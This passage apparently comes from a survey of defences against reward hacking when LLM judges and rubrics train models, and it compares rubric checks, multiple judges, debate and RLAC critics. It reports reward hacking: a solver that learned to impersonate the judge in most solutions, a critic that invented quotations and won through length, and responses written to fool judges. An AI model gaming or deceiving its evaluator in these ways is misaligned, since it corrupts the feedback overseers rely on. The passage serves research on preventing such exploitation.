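If justifications of the ruling on Dana's post became repetitive, such a system could add an item against repetition. But it can respond only to behaviour the policy has already produced and perhaps been rewarded for. The rubric writer also has to run throughout training.

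Changing the rubric during training makes progress harder to measure, because a score of 0.7 at step 300 may come from a stricter rubric than the same score at step 100. GRPO can still work normally if rollouts from the same step share a rubric, since it only compares those rollouts with each other. The trainer needs a separate, fixed test to see whether the policy is improving.

### Giving the judge less to decide

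Even a complete rubric depends on the judge applying it correctly. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Wang and colleagues at Huawei (2026) trained a model to answer questions about images, and reduced that dependence by having a program check as many rubric items as possible. If an item requires the time shown on a clock, for example, an LLM extracts the time from the model's answer and a program compares it with the correct one. An LLM judge scores only the remaining items. Failing any essential item reduces the whole reward to zero.

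The method also withholds information that could lead to false credit. The extractor isn't given the correct time, because it might report that time even if the policy never gave it. Neither the extractor nor the judge is given the image, because they might derive the answer from it and credit the policy with that answer.

To test these precautions, the team wrote 1,000 bad responses of four kinds and measured how often items wrongly received credit. The last three columns give the rates for three kinds. The fourth kind, irrelevant responses, rarely received credit under any set-up.

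| Set-up | Accuracy on ordinary responses | No final answer | Plausible but wrong | Written to fool the judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 95.0% | 11.5% | 5.6% | 18.0% |
| Image visible | 94.9% | 14.1% | 6.6% | 18.7% |
| Correct values visible | 94.6% | 15.7% | 7.5% | 22.4% |
| No program checks | 95.3% | 15.1% | 7.1% | 21.2% |

The four set-ups look about equally good on ordinary responses, though the one without program checks looks slightly better. A trainer who chose between them using only those responses would miss weaknesses that a policy could exploit. Even the full method gave false credit in 18% of the checks on responses written to fool it.

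The full method raised the model's average score on 15 benchmarks from 73.5% to between 77.7% and 78.2%, depending on the training data. Rewarding only the final answer raised it to between 76.4% and 77.4%. For both methods, the team reported the checkpoint that scored highest on those same benchmarks.

The judge needed its own training, which raised its accuracy on individual items from 71.7% to 95.0%. The training labels came from several leading models, so the judge could have learned any mistakes those models shared.

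A program could check little beyond the quotations in a justification of the ruling on Dana's post. The judge would need to see the post to notice an invented threat, so hiding the post wouldn't work. The trainer could instead hide the experts' verdict, which might stop the judge from crediting weak reasons just because they lead to the right answer.

### Using several judges

Training with different judges can produce quite different policies. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained the same 4-billion-parameter Qwen model separately with each of five judges, using the same rubrics. The model's HealthBench score was 25.7% before training and between 29.6% and 33.9% afterwards, depending on the judge. Training with the average of two judges' ratings gave 30.7%, between the 29.6% and 33.8% from training with each of those judges alone.

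The team's method, RaRE, gives more weight to a confident judge. Each judge rates an output from 1 to 5, and the trainer reads the probability $p(k)$ that the judge assigns to each rating $k$. The judge's average rating $E$, its confidence $c$ and the combined reward are

$$E = \sum_{k=1}^{5} k\,p(k), \qquad c = \frac{1}{1 + \text{Var}(k)}, \qquad r = \frac{1}{5}\cdot\frac{\sum_j c_j E_j}{\sum_j c_j}$$

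where $j$ runs over the judges. Suppose one judge is certain that a justification deserves a 4, while another is evenly split between 1 and 5. The second judge has an average rating of 3 and a variance of 4, so its confidence is 0.2, compared with 1 for the first. The combined rating is 3.83, where a plain average would give 3.5.

RaRE also discards rollouts on which the judges strongly disagree. In the medical runs, if the judges' ratings differed by more than 1.2 points, the trainer replaced the rollout's reward with the average reward of the remaining rollouts, which made its advantage zero.

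With DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-4o-mini as the judges, both parts were necessary:

| Reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 alone | 33.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini alone | 33.9% |
| Both, weighted by confidence | 33.0% |
| Both, discarding disagreements | 29.5% |
| Both, with weighting and discarding | 36.4% |

The result is sensitive to the threshold for discarding rollouts. In a test on 1,000 HealthBench prompts with another pair of judges, discarding about 5% of rollouts raised the score from 31.4% to 33.0%, but discarding about 2% lowered it to 27.3%. There is no obvious reason why discarding fewer rollouts would lower the score so much, so chance differences between training runs may explain part of the drop. The team also chose the medical threshold using HealthBench prompts, which could inflate the final score.

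On the GPQA science questions, RaRE scored 41.2% and the best single judge 40.6%, a difference that isn't statistically significant. For this comparison, the team chose the threshold on separate questions and trained each model five times.

RaRE doubles the number of judge calls, and the weighting works only with judges whose probabilities are available. A length penalty takes much less compute and counters one known bias, judges' preference for long responses. With GPT-4o-mini as the only judge, the penalty cut the share of responses that reached a 4,000-character limit from 43% to 0.2%, and the score on the 1,000 prompts rose from 29.6% to 31.4%.

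### Blind spots that judges share

Averaging two judges' scores halves a bias that only one of them has, but leaves a shared bias at full strength. Discarding cases where their scores disagree can't remove a shared bias either, because the bias cancels out of the difference between the scores, as it did for the training and reference judges in the previous section. If both judges give extra credit for a stock phrase, their scores will still agree, and training will reinforce the phrase.

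Discarding disagreements might even steer the policy towards shared biases. A rollout that exploits only one judge can get an advantage of zero, while one that exploits both can still get a positive one. Liu, Harrington and colleagues didn't test for this, but they acknowledge that their method leaves shared biases in place. They also warn that it can discard cases in which one judge is right to object. For instance, if only one judge noticed the invented threat in rollout C, the rollout could escape its penalty.

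Rao and Callison-Burch found that even judges from different companies can make many of the same mistakes. Correcting a shared mistake requires something the judges don't already have, such as a program's result, a human label or an argument that points out the fault.

### Adding an opponent

Debate training supplies that argument. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained one policy on competition mathematics in two roles. The policy writes a solution as the solver, then reads it and writes a short critique as the critic, with different instructions for each role. A weaker judge, which doesn't change during training, then reads both and votes eight times on whether the final answer is right.

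The solver's reward is the share of votes in its favour, and the critic gets the rest. If six of the eight votes support the solution, the solver gets 0.75 and the critic 0.25. After training, only the solver's first answer is used, so users never see the critic.

The judge could solve only about two-thirds of the problems itself. The researchers had the true answers, which they used to measure accuracy but kept out of the debate rewards:

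| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

Debate recovered about 45% of the gap between training on the judge alone and training on the true answers. The team acknowledges that its estimate of a 99.9% chance that debate has the higher peak is too confident, because it treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

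The results after the peak matter more than the 2-point gain. Without a critic, accuracy fell as training continued, and the judge got worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. The solver had learned to write passages that impersonated the judge, and by 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained them. With a critic, accuracy stayed close to its peak. That stability would be valuable on tasks without an answer key, where a trainer can't see when accuracy starts to fall.

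Simpler changes didn't work. The solver hacked a judge that chose between two solutions faster than one that assessed solutions one at a time. Requiring numbered steps lowered peak accuracy. In preliminary tests, using critics that didn't learn alongside the solver worked no better than using none.

### What the critic learned

The critic learned to exploit the judge too. In early experiments without a length limit, its critiques grew longer and it won almost every debate. The team therefore limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words in different runs, with a penalty for going over. The critic could still reason privately at any length.

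Within those limits, some critiques found steps that the solver had skipped, while others raised minor objections to the problem's wording. The critic was told to confirm correct solutions but rewarded for opposing them, and by late in training it rarely accepted that a solution was correct. A solver told to give wrong answers also learned from its reward to ignore that instruction and solve the problems.

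The critic behaved worse with a weaker judge, inventing quotations and using capital letters for emphasis. This judge had to answer in under 50 words without reasoning first. Letting the solver reply to the critique kept the weaker judge more accurate, but didn't help with the standard judge.

Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in a post also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, compare the ideal critic to a defence attorney who argues as strongly as possible whether or not the client is guilty. They accept that the critic may lie, as long as the solver improves. They also note that a word limit could prevent the critic from explaining a subtle but real error.

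Training the critic to criticise honestly was hard. In a separate experiment with access to the true answers, it learned to recognise wrong solutions quite well, but it improved only slowly when its reward depended on convincing the judge of the truth.

Debate also takes longer to train, because the team cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep training stable and used about half of each batch to train the critic instead of the solver.

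Other studies suggest that the result depends on the models. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* tested debate on programming and logic problems, without any training, and found that it helped in three of five pairings. It worked when the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of repeating them. Kenton and colleagues also describe an experiment by Wells and colleagues in which debate training made the solver more accurate, but the critic's hacking got worse.

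Moderation could be a harder test than mathematics. A judge can check whether a mathematical solution skipped a step, but a critic of the ruling on Dana's post could always argue that the exception for public jobs applies. On a case that divides moderators seven to three, both sides would have honest arguments, and the judge might reward the more forceful one. The tournament of moral arguments made verdicts more consistent but not better, so exchanging arguments may not be enough to improve them.

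### Checking the critic's claims

In debate, the critic can win by persuading the judge of something false. *RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by using an external validator to check the critic's claims. The critic reads an output and names one criterion that the output probably fails, such as the accuracy of a particular date. If the validator finds that the output fails, the critic gets a reward of 1 and the policy gets 0. If the output passes, the rewards are reversed.

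This works because an output that must satisfy every criterion is only as good as its worst result:

$$R(x, y) = \min_{c}\, R(x, y, c)$$

Here $R(x, y, c)$ is 1 if output $y$ for prompt $x$ satisfies criterion $c$, and 0 otherwise. Checking every possible criterion would be impractical or impossible, so the critic learns to find one that the output fails.

In one test, models wrote eight-sentence biographies and the validator checked facts against Wikipedia. RLAC raised the share of correct facts from 65.3% to 88.9% for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model. Checking every fact raised the share to 86.7% but took 5.7 times as many checks. On programming tasks, where the validator ran test cases, RLAC raised one model's average benchmark score from 50.8 to 53.2. Training on a fixed set of tests raised it to 52.3.

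Wu and colleagues also tested how much the critic's own training mattered, using a 4-billion-parameter model:

| Training | Correct facts per biography | Incorrect facts | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.6 | 12.1 | 61.9% |
| Critic that doesn't learn | 17.8 | 3.8 | 82.5% |
| Critic that learns | 21.6 | 4.8 | 81.7% |
| Validator gives random results | 19.8 | 12.8 | 60.7% |

With the fixed critic, the policy had the highest share of correct facts, but only because it wrote fewer facts. With a critic that learned, the policy wrote more correct facts and fewer incorrect ones. Using a random validator removed the benefit entirely, so the method depends on reliable checks.

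Judgement tasks often lack such checks. If a critic flags a threat in the justification as invented, a validator can look for the threat in Dana's post. If the critic flags a misreading of the exception, the validator would probably have to be another LLM, which would bring back judge error. RLAC also gives every failure the same penalty, so a wrong date counts as much as a false accusation.

### Which fault each remedy addresses

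The table compares the remedies by the three faults. Several entries are inferences from how the methods work, since most of the studies didn't measure the faults separately:

| Remedy | Judge error | Rubric gap | Judge bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric dropout | Slows exploitation of individual items | No | Little, if the bias affects every item |
| RubricArmor | Partly, through clearer items | Yes, if the attacker finds the gap | No |
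| Rubrics updated during training | Partly, through clearer items | Yes, once the gap shows in the policy's answers | No |
| Robust rubric rewards | Yes, for items a program can check | No | Avoids it for those items only |
| Several judges | Yes, for errors they don't share | No | Yes, for biases they don't share |
| Debate | Yes, if the critic exposes the error | Possibly, since the critic can raise any fault | Partly, but the critic can exploit it too |
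| RLAC | Yes, with a reliable validator | Yes, if the critic names the missing criterion | Yes, if the validator isn't an LLM |

Judge bias is the hardest of the three to remove, because most of these methods still rely on an LLM to decide what deserves credit. The surest protection is not to use an LLM for that decision, which is possible only for claims that can be checked without one.

A trainer could use both RubricArmor, which changes the rubric before training, and dropout, which changes which items count during training. Yang, Zhang and colleagues describe the two approaches as complementary but didn't test them together. Dropout would sometimes remove a repaired item that closed a gap, so the trainer might want to exempt those items.
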